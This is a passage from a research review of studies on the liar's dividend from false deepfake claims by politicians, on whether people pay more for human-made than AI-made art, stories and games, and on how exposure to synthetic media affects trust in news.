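Schiff and colleagues offer several explanations for that one success. Study 4 took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party feeling was high. Participants also knew more about the technology. In Study 1, 22% had not heard of software that makes fake videos, compared with 8% in Study 4. In a summary for Brookings, the researchers suggested that false claims of deepfakery may work better as awareness grows. The two samples also came from different survey companies, so the difference between the studies may have nothing to do with time.

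The Bayesian example from earlier in this report suggests why video evidence has held up against false claims of fakery and why it may stop doing so. A video of a minister taking cash made the viewer 99% sure of the minister's guilt when forgery was hard and 75% sure when it was easy. Suppose that innocent politicians always deny such a video and that half of the guilty ones do. A denial then halves the odds that the minister took the money. This lowers the viewer's confidence from 99% to 98% when forgery is hard, but from 75% to 60% when it is easy.

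The example also implies that false denials become less effective as more guilty politicians make them, because a denial is evidence of innocence only if some of the guilty would confess. If every guilty politician denied everything, a denial would carry no information and a careful viewer would ignore it.

All five experiments predate the spread of convincing generated video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies 2024 as the first election year in which people produced synthetic political recordings on a large scale. An experiment from early 2024 comes closest to testing video under those conditions.

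Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 German adults genuine footage of one of two American state politicians speaking with slurred speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. German participants were unlikely to know either politician. The researchers wanted this because half of the videos in Schiff and colleagues' experiments had been somewhat familiar to participants.

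Participants rated the two politicians higher for leadership ability after they claimed a deepfake (means of 4.39 and 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 7) than after they apologised (2.97 and 3.01). The difference is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage over an apology in Study 3. Participants who read the claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

But the experiment had no group that saw no response, and an apology for being drunk at work is a confession that would hurt any leader's ratings. Some or even most of the gap may therefore come from harm done by the apology, with the false claim adding little. The researchers' breakdown also suggests this, since only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap ran through the belief that the video was manipulated. The experiment shows that lying beats confessing even when there is a video, but it didn't test whether lying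 beats silence. The denials in Schiff and colleagues' video experiments mostly failed to do so.

Even so, one result suggests that video has lost some of its force as evidence. Participants rated how manipulated the clip looked on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant undecided. Those who read an apology from the first politician, which in effect admitted that the footage was real, still gave an average rating of 4.09. The question came with a definition of deepfakes, which may have caused some of the suspicion, and the clips were in English, a foreign language for most participants.

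### Two cases from Sudan

Unlike laboratory participants, commenters on social media have reason to argue with a politician, and in Sudan they had a real denial to argue with. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed comments on posts from the war between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. In July 2023, after a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol talking with two colleagues leaked, he announced on X that AI had generated it. Investigators established that it was authentic.

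Mohamed coded 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post. Of these, 91.4% rejected the claim that AI had made the recording, 2.9% were uncertain and 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason for rejection was that AI could not have produced the recording, and commenters mentioned its local slang, inside jokes and overlapping voices. Others demanded that Ardol answer for the remarks, or said they had known for years what kind of person Ardol was. One told Ardol that nobody would bother to fake the voice of someone so unimportant.

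A liar's dividend of 1.9% is hardly worth having, but some of the reasons it is so small are temporary. A commenter who trusted the recording because AI in 2023 could not handle overlapping voices would have to reconsider today. Ardol's bad reputation, however, would count against the denial no matter how good the software became.

Mohamed coded 106 comments under a March 2024 post with a fake recording, in which an AI clone of the voice of Sudan's army leader, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to plan attacks on civilians. Of these comments, 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it. Only 10.3% of the reasons Mohamed identified for distrust concerned AI or fakery. More than a third concerned the person who posted the recording, and 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording as real but disputed what it meant. People rejected the fake mostly because they disliked the person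 who posted it or supported the general, so they might just as easily have rejected a real recording.

Many Sudanese did reject genuine evidence when the false claim suited them. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead and that footage of him alive was AI-generated. Analysts using detection tools found that the footage was not AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports of 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after the rumour began. Of these, 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest doubted it or were unsure. Among the 557 people who answered a question about hearing of the death, a third said the news had made them happy. Listeners had no comparable reason to welcome a politician's excuse for embarrassing remarks.

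Mohamed's coding also had a category for commenters who considered it irrelevant whether a recording was genuine, but it must have been nearly empty. The other categories account for 101 of the 105 comments under Ardol's post, which leaves four that could have been indifferent. Under the fake recording of al-Burhan, nine comments neither trusted nor distrusted the post. Both figures are upper limits because they include off-topic comments. But as with the Sora videos, people who do not care seldom comment, and Mohamed sampled the most-liked comments, which favour strong opinions. The comments are therefore evidence that some people care whether a recording is genuine, but not of how common that concern is.

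### Denials elsewhere

Schiff and colleagues based their rallying denial partly on Jim Fouts, an American mayor. In 2017 Fouts called recordings of derogatory comments about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes" and accused opponents of releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts confirmed that the recordings were real.

In the same year, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that there were fake photographs going back to 2012 and that people should be patient. Independent observers found the reporting of the violence credible, and Dastis had not identified any false pictures of it. To make his point, he only had to mention that some fakes exist, which is hard to refute because it is true.

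In a well-known recent case, a video circulated on 1 September 2025 of someone throwing a black bag and a long white object out of an upstairs window of the White House. Donald Trump told reporters the next day that it had to be fake because the windows were heavy and sealed, according to AP's *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI*. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the president's own staff had already confirmed that the footage was real. Trump added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

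A White House official had told *Time* that the video showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. After Trump spoke, *Time* rewrote its article to lead with his remarks and to say that the official's statement had "implied" the video was real, according to Gizmodo, which thought the official had gone well beyond implying it. Trump's denial didn't hold up, since his staff's explanation was already public, but it still helped him because *Time* now presented a plain fact as one side of a disagreement.

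### What a dividend says about the audience

Calling a recording fake helps a politician only if the audience cares whether it is real. Suppose a politician loses support over a scandal in proportion to how sure people are that it happened. A denial that cuts the share of believers from 44% to 36%, as in Study 5, would then reduce the loss by about a fifth. If the audience didn't care what was real, the same fall in belief would not reduce the loss at all.

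So a liar's dividend is evidence against reality apathy, at least as a description of American voters judging politicians in 2021 and 2022. The text experiments also show no sign that the dividend was fading. The gain from the uncertainty denial was 0.19 standard deviations in Study 1 and 0.24 in the identical Study 4, 21 months later, while the gain from the rallying denial went from 0.15 to 0.21. Differences that small could be due to chance, and the samples came from different companies, but indifference would have lowered the figures.

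The liar's dividend may not show that voters care about authenticity. Support rose in several of the studies without any measurable fall in belief, and Schiff and colleagues suggest that voters might simply admire a politician who fights back against the press. Supporters who reward the denial without believing it don't need to care whether the recording is genuine, so their loyalty would produce a dividend even in an electorate indifferent to authenticity. The new support was concentrated in the politician's own party, which fits this explanation well.

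The fact-check in Study 2 helps distinguish the two explanations. Learning that the remark was genuine gave voters a reason to change their minds if they cared about the truth, but not if they had rewarded the politician for defiance. Support returned to its level without the denial, which suggests that voters cared about the truth. This is one small effect from 2021, for written reports, and nobody has yet repeated the test with video that viewers know could be machine-made.

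## Do people act on their stated preference for the genuine?

The voters in Schiff and colleagues' experiments said whom they would support, but none had to vote or donate. Much of the evidence that people care about authenticity also comes from stated preferences. When people have to pay, the preference for human work often almost disappears, and in one real-money market buyers paid more for the AI version.

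### What people say they want

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked US adults how important it was to them to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people. In total, 76% said it was extremely (46%) or very (30%) important, and only 6% said it was not too important or not at all important. More than half (53%) had little or no confidence that they could tell.

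Answering that question did not require people to give anything up. The survey's seven questions about AI's involvement came a little closer to a real choice, because several asked people to imagine something they already liked. Kennedy reports that 71% would like a political candidate less if AI had helped write a speech they liked, and 56% would think less of a news article that had informed them if AI had helped write it. For a painting, 49% would think less of it and 48% said their opinion would not change. For a song, the shares were 38% and 58%.

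If 76% think it important to tell AI content from human content and 58% would like an AI song just as much, at least 34% must hold both views. Many people therefore want to know whether content is AI-made without intending to act on it.

Young adults objected the most to AI art. Among those under 30, 66% said they would like a painting less if AI made it, compared with 36% of people aged 65 and over. For a song, the figures were 53% and 26%. This is hard to reconcile with Meguellati and colleagues' claim that older people are the ones who look for authenticity.

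Pew surveyed 5,119 adults about AI again in 2026. The results in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) cover chatbots and regulation. They show that 49% use chatbots and 59% distrust companies to manage the technology. These figures can't serve as a repeat of the 2025 question, because distrusting AI companies differs from wanting to know who painted a picture.

### The AI disclosure penalty

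Label experiments test how people react to a real text. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* summarizes the largest set, 16 experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran with about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. ChatGPT wrote all the poems and stories, but the researchers told only some readers this and let others believe that a person had written them. In the first experiment, 1,342 Americans each read one of six poems, labeled as written by ChatGPT or by "a poet", and rated its quality, its creativity and how much they enjoyed it.

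Across the 16 experiments, disclosure lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, so a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7. The penalty was small, but nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced it. They moved stories from the first person to the third, compared poetry with prose, described the AI in more human terms, and presented the text as a collaboration between a person and a machine. In one experiment, the penalty shrank for stories about aliens on ratings of creativity and enjoyment, but not of quality.

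Raj, Berg and Seamans attribute the penalty for text labelled as AI-written to a lack of authenticity, meaning that readers do not accept the text as a person's own expression. In an experiment with prose fiction, the penalty disappeared once the researchers accounted for how authentic readers had found the story. But it also disappeared when they accounted for the story's emotional effect, its meaningfulness or how human it seemed. The label had lowered all of these ratings, so it's hard to say which of them drove the others. A reader put off by the word "ChatGPT" may simply give lower ratings on everything.

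### Would they pay less for the ending?

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether the penalty affects how people spend their money. In December 2024 they gave 654 Americans a story about a professor who cannot finish a novel and whose student has been using AI. GPT-4 had written the story in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT had.

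The story stopped in the middle. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend transcribing text for it. The researchers drew a price at random, as in the auctions described in the first section.

Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But both groups offered about 18 cents for the ending, a difference of 0.2 cents, or 1.1%. The amount of work they offered differed by 1.7% and the time they spent reading by about 2%. None of these three differences was statistically significant.

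Abel and Johnson conclude that bias in ratings may not carry over into payment, but their figures are also consistent with a small effect on payment. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for its ending, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings would predict offers only about 1.3 cents lower. The experiment could rule out only effects on payment larger than 0.18 standard deviations. Unless the offers clustered very tightly within the 50-cent range, 1.3 cents is smaller than that, and the experiment could easily have missed it.

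Even people who claimed to prefer human writing did not clearly act on that preference. Some 36.6% said they would have paid more for a human story (or less for an AI one). Most of them gave as a reason that human writing means more, and nearly two thirds that they care about writers' livelihoods. Within this group, readers of the AI-labelled story rated it half a standard deviation lower than those who believed it was Brown's, but offered about the same for the ending. The group contained only around 240 people, so there could be a moderate difference in offers, but not one as large as their answers suggest.

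Everyone in the experiment had already read half of the story, and wanting to know what happens next may outweigh scruples about the author. People who would never open an AI story had no chance to refuse. Abel and Johnson also point out that participants decided in private, while a book buyer may pay extra partly so that others can see them supporting a human author.

### Songs, pictures and computer games

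People do seem to offer less for music when they know AI made it. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, had 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music judge human-made and AI-generated songs, and revealed only to some of them which songs were AI-generated. Listeners generally couldn't tell the difference themselves. Those who weren't told liked the AI songs slightly better and put the same monetary value on both kinds. Those who were told were less keen to hear the AI songs again and offered less for them.

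Pop listeners account for most of this effect, the three researchers write in ProMarket. Their earlier study of 425 people, which used only electronic dance music, found no penalty. Perhaps fans of a genre built on synthesizers and drum machines mind machine composition less.

Auctions of pictures gave a different result. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) planned to sell human-made and AI-generated art to 240 people in a laboratory, after picking out pictures whose origin people could not guess. The title of their 2025 paper gives the outcome, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. But the design had only 60 people for each version, so it could reliably detect only gaps of about half a standard deviation or more. Bids had a standard deviation of about £2.33, so a premium of around £1 for human work could have gone undetected.

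Timo Heinrich joined the three for a larger test in the summer of 2026. Under their plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), participants get £12 each and bid secretly in groups of four, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Some bid on prints of human-made pictures or Midjourney images, and others bid on mugs bearing haiku by human poets or the language model Claude. Everyone knows whether a human or an AI made the picture or poem. With 252 people per version, the test can detect a gap in bids of about 58 pence. The researchers expected lower bids for the AI versions of both products.

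Their paper, *A Silver Lining?*, came out on 23 July 2026, according to a notice at Hamburg University of Technology. The change from "no" to a question mark in the title may mean that the larger test complicated the earlier finding of indifference, but the title is weak evidence without the prices.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the fullest test so far, created a small market for computer games. In the first of its three studies, 296 Americans designed simple games by instructing an AI coding agent. They then stated how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play another person's game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it had started from. The market also included games that an AI had designed on its own.

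Buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's, so the AI earned 27% more. The human designers' amateur status doesn't fully explain the gap, because the researchers also recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and 549 new buyers paid less for this group's games than for the AI's.

Some buyers knew who had designed each game and others did not. Across all the studies combined, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who did not know and 6.0 cents among those who did. The informed buyers had taken in the information, since they correctly recalled the designer for 92.8% of the games.

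These figures give a rough estimate of *V*, the extra value of genuineness in the payment model from the first section. Without a label, buyers put the chance of a human designer at about 59% for the AI's games and 58% for people's. The label made them nearly certain, so it should have reduced the AI's lead by about *V*. The lead shrank by 0.8 cents, or some 2% of the price of a human-designed game. Working back from the reported p-value of 0.79, the true effect could be anywhere from widening the AI's lead by about 5 cents to narrowing it by about 7 cents, which is nearly a fifth of the price.

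The experiment also tested a reason that Abel and Johnson's readers had given, sympathy for the maker's livelihood. Some buyers learned that their payment would go to the game's designer, and others that it wouldn't affect the designer's earnings. The two groups valued human games about equally, so this sympathy didn't raise prices here.

But "human-made" had a weak meaning in this market. People had designed those games with an AI, and buyers could see this on the label. A buyer who wants something made by human hands might see little difference between a person instructing a coding agent and an AI instructing the same agent.

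### Why the price gap comes and goes

| Experiment | What people could pay for | What changed when they learned AI had made it |
|---|---|---|
| Abel and Johnson | The end of a short story | Offers differed by 0.2 cents in about 18 (not significant) |
| Friedrichsen and colleagues | Songs | Lower offers, mainly from pop listeners |
| Lane and colleagues | Pictures, at auction | Indifference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A minute of a computer game | The AI's lead went from 6.8 to 6.0 cents (not significant) |

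One likely reason for the disagreement is whether people see human and AI work side by side. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) asked the same question in two experiments. In one, 250 people rated works of art on a scale, and in the other, 102 people chose between two works. The results conflicted, and the preference for human art appeared in the forced choice. Someone rating a single picture has no other picture to compare it with. The experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* are consistent with this explanation, since human-labelled art gained value when it was shown next to art with an AI label.

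Abel and Johnson's readers each saw one story, and bidders in the 2026 auctions see only human-made items or only AI-made ones. Both designs therefore probably understate a preference that shoppers might show if a shop stocked both kinds with clear labels. But the lack of comparison can't fully explain the results, because most buyers in the first games study saw both kinds and the labels still didn't significantly change what they paid.

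What people are buying may matter more. *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (East Carolina University, 2026) describes research in which participants had similar emotional responses to human and AI art but considered the human pieces worth more. Someone who wants a minute of fun or the end of a story is paying for the response, which doesn't depend much on who made the work, while someone buying a picture to hang on the wall is also paying for something to own and talk about. This explanation is only a guess, and the laboratory auctions count against it because the bidders were buying art to keep.

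Incentives could also explain why disclosing AI use lowers a story's ratings but not what people pay for it. A rating costs nothing, so people can use it to express disapproval of AI as well as an opinion of the story. When money is at stake, they have a reason to leave the disapproval out. If this is right, the disclosure penalty partly measures people's views on AI.

The evidence is weakest on how the kind of content affects people's choices. Americans object most strongly to AI in political speeches and news, but all four experiments in the table involved sales of entertainment or art. The closest test for news is Adena and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI label on a picture hardly changed how many readers asked for the outlet's free newsletter. The finding that people do not pay for authenticity therefore comes from the areas where they were least likely to say they cared about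 it.

### When nobody says who made it

Outside experiments, people usually have to guess who made a song or a picture, and they tend to guess that a person made the ones they like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of the blog *Astral Codex Ten* looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and said which ones a person had made. The median reader got 60% right.

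Readers judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures, including the AI-generated ones. People may enjoy a picture more when they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Readers chose their favourite after judging all the pictures, so some may have picked from those they had already called human. In an experiment with poems, though, 230 people rated the poems before judging who wrote them, and they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a human poet for each extra point they gave on a seven-point scale.

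Readers who disliked AI art still often picked it as a favourite. Among those with the most negative opinion, 47% of favourites were AI-generated, compared with 60% among the most positive. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of readers named an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made. Someone can therefore firmly prefer human art, sincerely act on that preference, and still choose a good deal of AI art. The readers were volunteers from one blog's audience, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

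Some book buyers suspect AI when they dislike what they have bought. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and used a language model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The suspicion was clear in 4.4% of the reviews. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening books were next, at 5.7%.

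Reviewers who suspected AI complained much more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation. Some cited evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing. Dibia's sample therefore can't show how many buyers would have objected to a good book by an AI, but it does show that unhappy buyers see AI authorship as a reason to warn others. The warnings are easy to miss, because the book that attracted the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars.

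Dibia also cites research that matched 14,419 self-published novels to Amazon sales records. Books with a lot of apparently AI-written text sold on a commercial scale and took top positions from other books. None of them disclosed the use of AI, so their readers could not act on a preference for human authors.

Sales data from other markets are no easier to interpret. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam in which sales rose and human creators lost ground after an online marketplace began to admit AI-generated images. App buyers, however, have been less receptive to AI-made products, and Fortune (2026) reports two possible explanations. Inexperienced people may be using AI to make worse apps, or buyers may want scarcity and a human contribution. Only the second would be demand for authenticity, and sales figures alone are not enough to distinguish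 the two.

### Paying to find out

People could also act on their stated concern by paying to learn where something came from. *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025) put a price on this information in an experiment with 158 students in Japan. In each of 22 rounds, the students read a short news article and estimated what percentage of it AI had written. Half of the students read articles extended or written by GPT-2, an early and clumsy language model, and the other half read articles from the much better GPT-4o.

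Before each half of the experiment, students stated how much they would pay, up to 500 yen a round, for help from either a ChatGPT-based detector or a chat with another student, depending on their group. They offered more for the detector, although it improved their accuracy no more than the chat did. After seeing their scores for the first 11 rounds, students became more likely to raise their bids for the detector. Even with help, they did worse on the GPT-4o articles than if they had answered "50%" every time.

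Students bid no more for help with the GPT-4o articles, which were much harder to judge. In the payment model, people who are less able to judge for themselves should pay more for good information. But the help was also worth less on these articles, so students may have cared even though their bids did not rise.

The students wanted the information partly because accurate answers earned them up to 2,300 yen. Their bids therefore reflect their faith in the detector more than their curiosity, and they show that people will pay for a judgment about origin no better than a fellow student's opinion. To measure the concern that three quarters of Americans expressed to Pew, researchers would have to offer readers a reliable judgment, with no reward for accurate answers, and see who still pays.

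## Does growing exposure change how much people value authenticity?

The experiments with stories, songs and games measured what people would pay at a single moment, so they could not show whether living among synthetic media changes that amount. The strongest test, described in the first section, would vary exposure at random. Few studies come close to it, and each carries out only part of it. In the largest, newspaper readers were shown how bad they are at judging AI pictures, and researchers then tracked how much they read and whether they kept their subscriptions.

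### A quiz for newspaper readers

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* ran the quiz between 25 February and 9 March 2025. It invited subscribers by email and 1% of its website's visitors through a pop-up window, and 17,199 people took part. Campante and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of two versions. In the AI version, 8,525 readers saw three pairs of pictures and said which picture in each pair was AI-generated, or answered "both" or "none". In the geography version, 8,674 readers saw similar pairs of real pictures and said which countries they showed.

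Readers who took the AI version got 28% of the answers right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and more than a third got none right. Those who took the geography version got 88% right. Besides warning people about fakes, the AI quiz therefore let them fail at spotting some.

| Measure | Average | Change caused by the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about disinformation (0 to 6) | 5.6 | +0.22 |
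| Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (up to 3) | 2.9 | −0.02 |
| Stated willingness to pay for a subscription | 21.0 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Daily visits over the first three days | 4.7 | +0.11 |
| Still subscribed after five months | 96.5% | +1.2 points |

Concern rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a clear effect given that most readers were already close to the top of the scale. Trust fell in all six outlets and platforms in the survey, from the public broadcasters to TikTok, but only by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations.

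The figures for visits and subscriptions come from about 6,000 readers whose survey answers the researchers could link to their accounts. In the first three days, the AI quiz raised visits by about 2.5%, or one extra visit for every three readers. The effect faded from 0.08 extra visits per reader per day over the first five days to 0.06 over the next five and 0.03 by the third week. Only the 0.08 figure was statistically significant.

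Subscriptions changed more. After five months, about 4.1% of the geography group had cancelled, compared with about 2.9% of the AI group. Campante et al. (2025), in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, value this reduction of nearly a third at €456,000 a year for the newspaper. But with about 3,000 readers in each group, the gap is fewer than 40 subscriptions, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from under a tenth to about half. The researchers had registered browsing and subscriptions as main outcomes before the quiz began.

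### Who responded

The extra visits came from people who already read the newspaper a lot. Heavy readers made about 0.26 more visits a day than their usual 11.5, while light readers made no more than before. The quiz had raised concern equally in both groups, so worry about fakes seems to have strengthened the reading habit only in people who already had it.

This matters because 94% of the quiz-takers subscribed to one respected newspaper. They already thought its reporting was worth paying for, and the quiz may have reminded them why. Someone who subscribes to nothing could react to the same quiz by following less news, the response Ovadya feared. The sample included only 1,004 non-subscribers, and the light readers did not respond to the quiz, which is a reason not to expect much from people with weaker ties to a newspaper.

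The researchers tested other explanations for why readers came back. Readers who took the AI quiz did not click on more articles about AI afterwards, so greater interest in the topic does not explain their return. Excluding people who had taken other surveys on the newspaper's site did not change the result. Because the study compared two quizzes, it also rules out the possibility that just any quiz would have brought readers back. It does not rule out that a humbling quiz on another subject would have done so.

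### What the quiz says about value

Readers who trusted the newspaper slightly less then used it slightly more. The variance model described earlier predicts this when a careful outlet loses less trust than its alternatives. On the trust scale, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* lost 0.02 points and the tabloid *Bild* lost 0.05, and this wider gap in trust could by itself explain the extra visits. The experiment therefore supports the idea that fakes can help trusted outlets, but it provides no evidence that readers came to care more about genuineness.

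Readers also did not offer to pay more. Their stated willingness to pay averaged 21, presumably in euros a month, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 1.3%. Price reports a 3.5% rise among readers who struggled most with the quiz. But how much readers struggled was not random, and if that group offered 3.5% more while the overall average did not change, the others must have offered less. This is the reverse of most of the payment experiments, where people said they preferred human work but then hardly paid for it. Readers here did not say they would pay more, but they cancelled less often.

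The quiz also lasted only four minutes, whereas people live among synthetic media for years. It drew their attention to fakery and, in effect, showed them that they could not spot it. People who scroll past AI pictures every day get far more exposure but no score, and may never notice that the pictures are fake. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when people realise how good fakes have become than of what happens when they get used to them.

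The same team has since tried a longer lesson. Campante and colleagues (2025), in *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, registered a trial with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers. In the last days of September 2025, the newspaper emailed one group an article on spotting deepfake videos with a built-in quiz, emailed a second group an unrelated article, and sent a third group no email. The registry entry contains no results, but the group without an email should make it possible to separate the effect of the article's subject from the effect of hearing from the newspaper.

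### A survey one year later

A follow-up survey in February 2026 found no difference in concern or trust between the AI quiz and control groups. The survey did not measure visits, subscriptions or willingness to pay, so it does not show whether the benefit to the newspaper had vanished. Campante and colleagues also describe its 1,683 respondents as a different sample from the original one.

The extra worry had probably worn off by the time of the survey, since the data rule out a remaining effect on concern of more than about a third of the original. The trust ratings were less informative because nearly all respondents gave the newspaper the highest score, for an average of 2.997 out of 3. This suggests that mainly the most loyal readers had replied.

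The two groups may also have ended up alike because a year of increasingly realistic AI video taught the geography group what the other group learned from the quiz. If so, both groups would have become more worried. Average concern was slightly lower in the second survey (5.4) than in the first (5.6), which counts against this explanation, but the surveys used different samples, so comparing them is a poor way to measure a trend.

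### Human art next to AI art

Exposure might also change what people think of human work. According to Columbia Business School, C. Blaine Horton Jr., Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found that the same painting looks better to people who have just seen one labelled as AI-made.

In three of the six experiments, people rated two paintings in a row. In the relevant comparison, the second painting was always labelled as human-made, while the first was labelled as human-made for some people and AI-made for others. The second painting got higher ratings when it followed an AI-labelled one, although the painting itself was the same. The first of these experiments, with 405 people, found this effect for qualities such as skill and emotional power, and the second, with 789 people, found it for creativity. The third repeated the creativity result with a larger set of pictures and 709 people chosen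 to represent the US population. Its test statistic implies an increase of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

A similar effect appeared when a painting's label credited a human artist working with an AI program. People who had first seen an AI-labelled painting attributed 54% of the work to the human, compared with 37% among those who had first seen a human-labelled painting.

This is the best evidence that synthetic content can make human work look more valuable by comparison, but it comes from people rating a human picture immediately after seeing a single AI-labelled one. Ratings often shift with whatever came just before, and the shift may not last. The effect also depended on labels, and in a feed without them, people have nothing to contrast the human pictures with.

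The gain was in how creative people found the human painting, which is not the same as what they would pay for it. The school's summary goes further, suggesting that artists who stress that they work without AI could get higher prices. Horton advises them to tell visitors at art fairs that algorithms produce much of the art sold on Etsy. Yet the three researchers thought AI would very likely lower the average price of art, because the market would fill with cheap pictures that buyers value less.

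Horton also describes the opposite effect in chess. When chess programs arrived, people thought less of grandmasters' skill, because the programs made the game look easier to master than it is. Seeing one AI picture may make the next human picture look impressive, but seeing them for years may make painting look easy.

### A marketplace that let AI in

In December 2022 a large seller of stock images began to accept AI-generated work. It required a visible label on every AI image and banned AI images from some parts of the site, including pictures with brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used this as a natural experiment. They treated each search keyword as a market and compared changes in sales and production over the same months between markets that admitted AI images and markets that did not. According to Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters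 the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, their data covered more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 producers.

The estimates have since moved a good deal, as the abstract of a May 2026 talk by Goldberg (2026), *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, shows:

| Change after AI images arrived | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
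| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | fell substantially | −28% |

The direction is the same in both versions, but the sizes are uncertain. The conclusion about variety changed more. The 2025 paper estimated that variety had risen by 28% to 35%, depending on the measure. The 2026 abstract emphasizes that AI images cluster heavily around similar content, which may limit what they add, and that artists who work without AI have moved into niches.

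Based on the 2026 figures, a market that used to sell 100 images would now sell 182, with 72 made by people without AI and 110, about 60% of the total, made by AI. Buyers could see the labels and every image cost the same, so many knowingly chose AI work without a discount.

The figures also allow a rough test of the scarcity view. If the spread of AI images had made buyers value human work more, sales per artist should have risen among those who kept working without AI. But the number of these artists fell by 29% and their total sales by 28%, so sales per artist barely changed. Goldberg thinks the weaker artists were the ones who left, which alone should have raised the average. The artists who stayed therefore probably sold somewhat less than before.

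Stock pictures are a weak test of the demand for authenticity, however. A journalist writing about petrol prices needs a picture of a woman filling up a car, and nobody expects her to be a real customer. Buyers prefer pictures that other sites have not used, because search engines rank them higher, and AI makes new pictures cheap to supply. Prices were also fixed, so human artists could not charge a premium, and the study could not have detected one as an auction would.

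The study does not show that buyers changed their minds about human work, either. They may never have cared who made their illustrations, but had no AI images to buy before December 2022.

AI and non-AI work coexisted in markets for pictures of people, while markets for other subjects lost more of their non-AI artists. Goldberg and Lam think this is partly because a recognisable person must sign a release before anyone can sell their picture, and such a release is harder to get for a generated face. In small niche markets, production shifted almost entirely to AI.

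### Suspicion in a mixed crowd

Buyers of stock images see AI and human work side by side and accept both. Mixing the two does more damage when people are judging a person. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked Americans to rate how much they would trust Airbnb hosts based on short written profiles. Real hosts had written all of the profiles. In the first experiment, half the 389 participants read that an AI system had written every profile from information the hosts supplied, and watched a ten-second demonstration of the supposed system. Both groups gave the hosts an average of 66.6 out of 100.

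In the second experiment, participants learned that AI had written some of the profiles but not which ones. For the hosts whom people had trusted most in earlier research, each step towards "definitely AI-generated" on a six-point scale went with a drop of 2.5 points in trust. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. People distrusted profiles they thought were AI-written when they believed they were seeing a mixture, but not when they believed AI had written all of them.

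In a third experiment with 208 participants, some saw labels stating which profiles were AI-made. They also trusted those profiles less, so uncertainty about the source did not explain the distrust. Jakesch and colleagues think that a mixture of AI-made and human-written profiles makes people notice the source and use it as a clue. When every profile has the same source, it can't help them choose between hosts. Participants who explained their distrust said the profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, and rarely complained of inaccuracy. One thought a host who used AI was lazy and wondered "what else they'll be lazy about".

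*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists later experiments that found a similar loss of trust beyond lodgings, in chats, online dating and email.

In the third experiment, people rated the profiles that seemed human slightly higher when they believed others were AI-made, but the difference was not significant. This differs from Horton, White and Iyengar's finding for paintings, perhaps because viewers expect creativity of a painter but nothing special of a host who writes their own profile.

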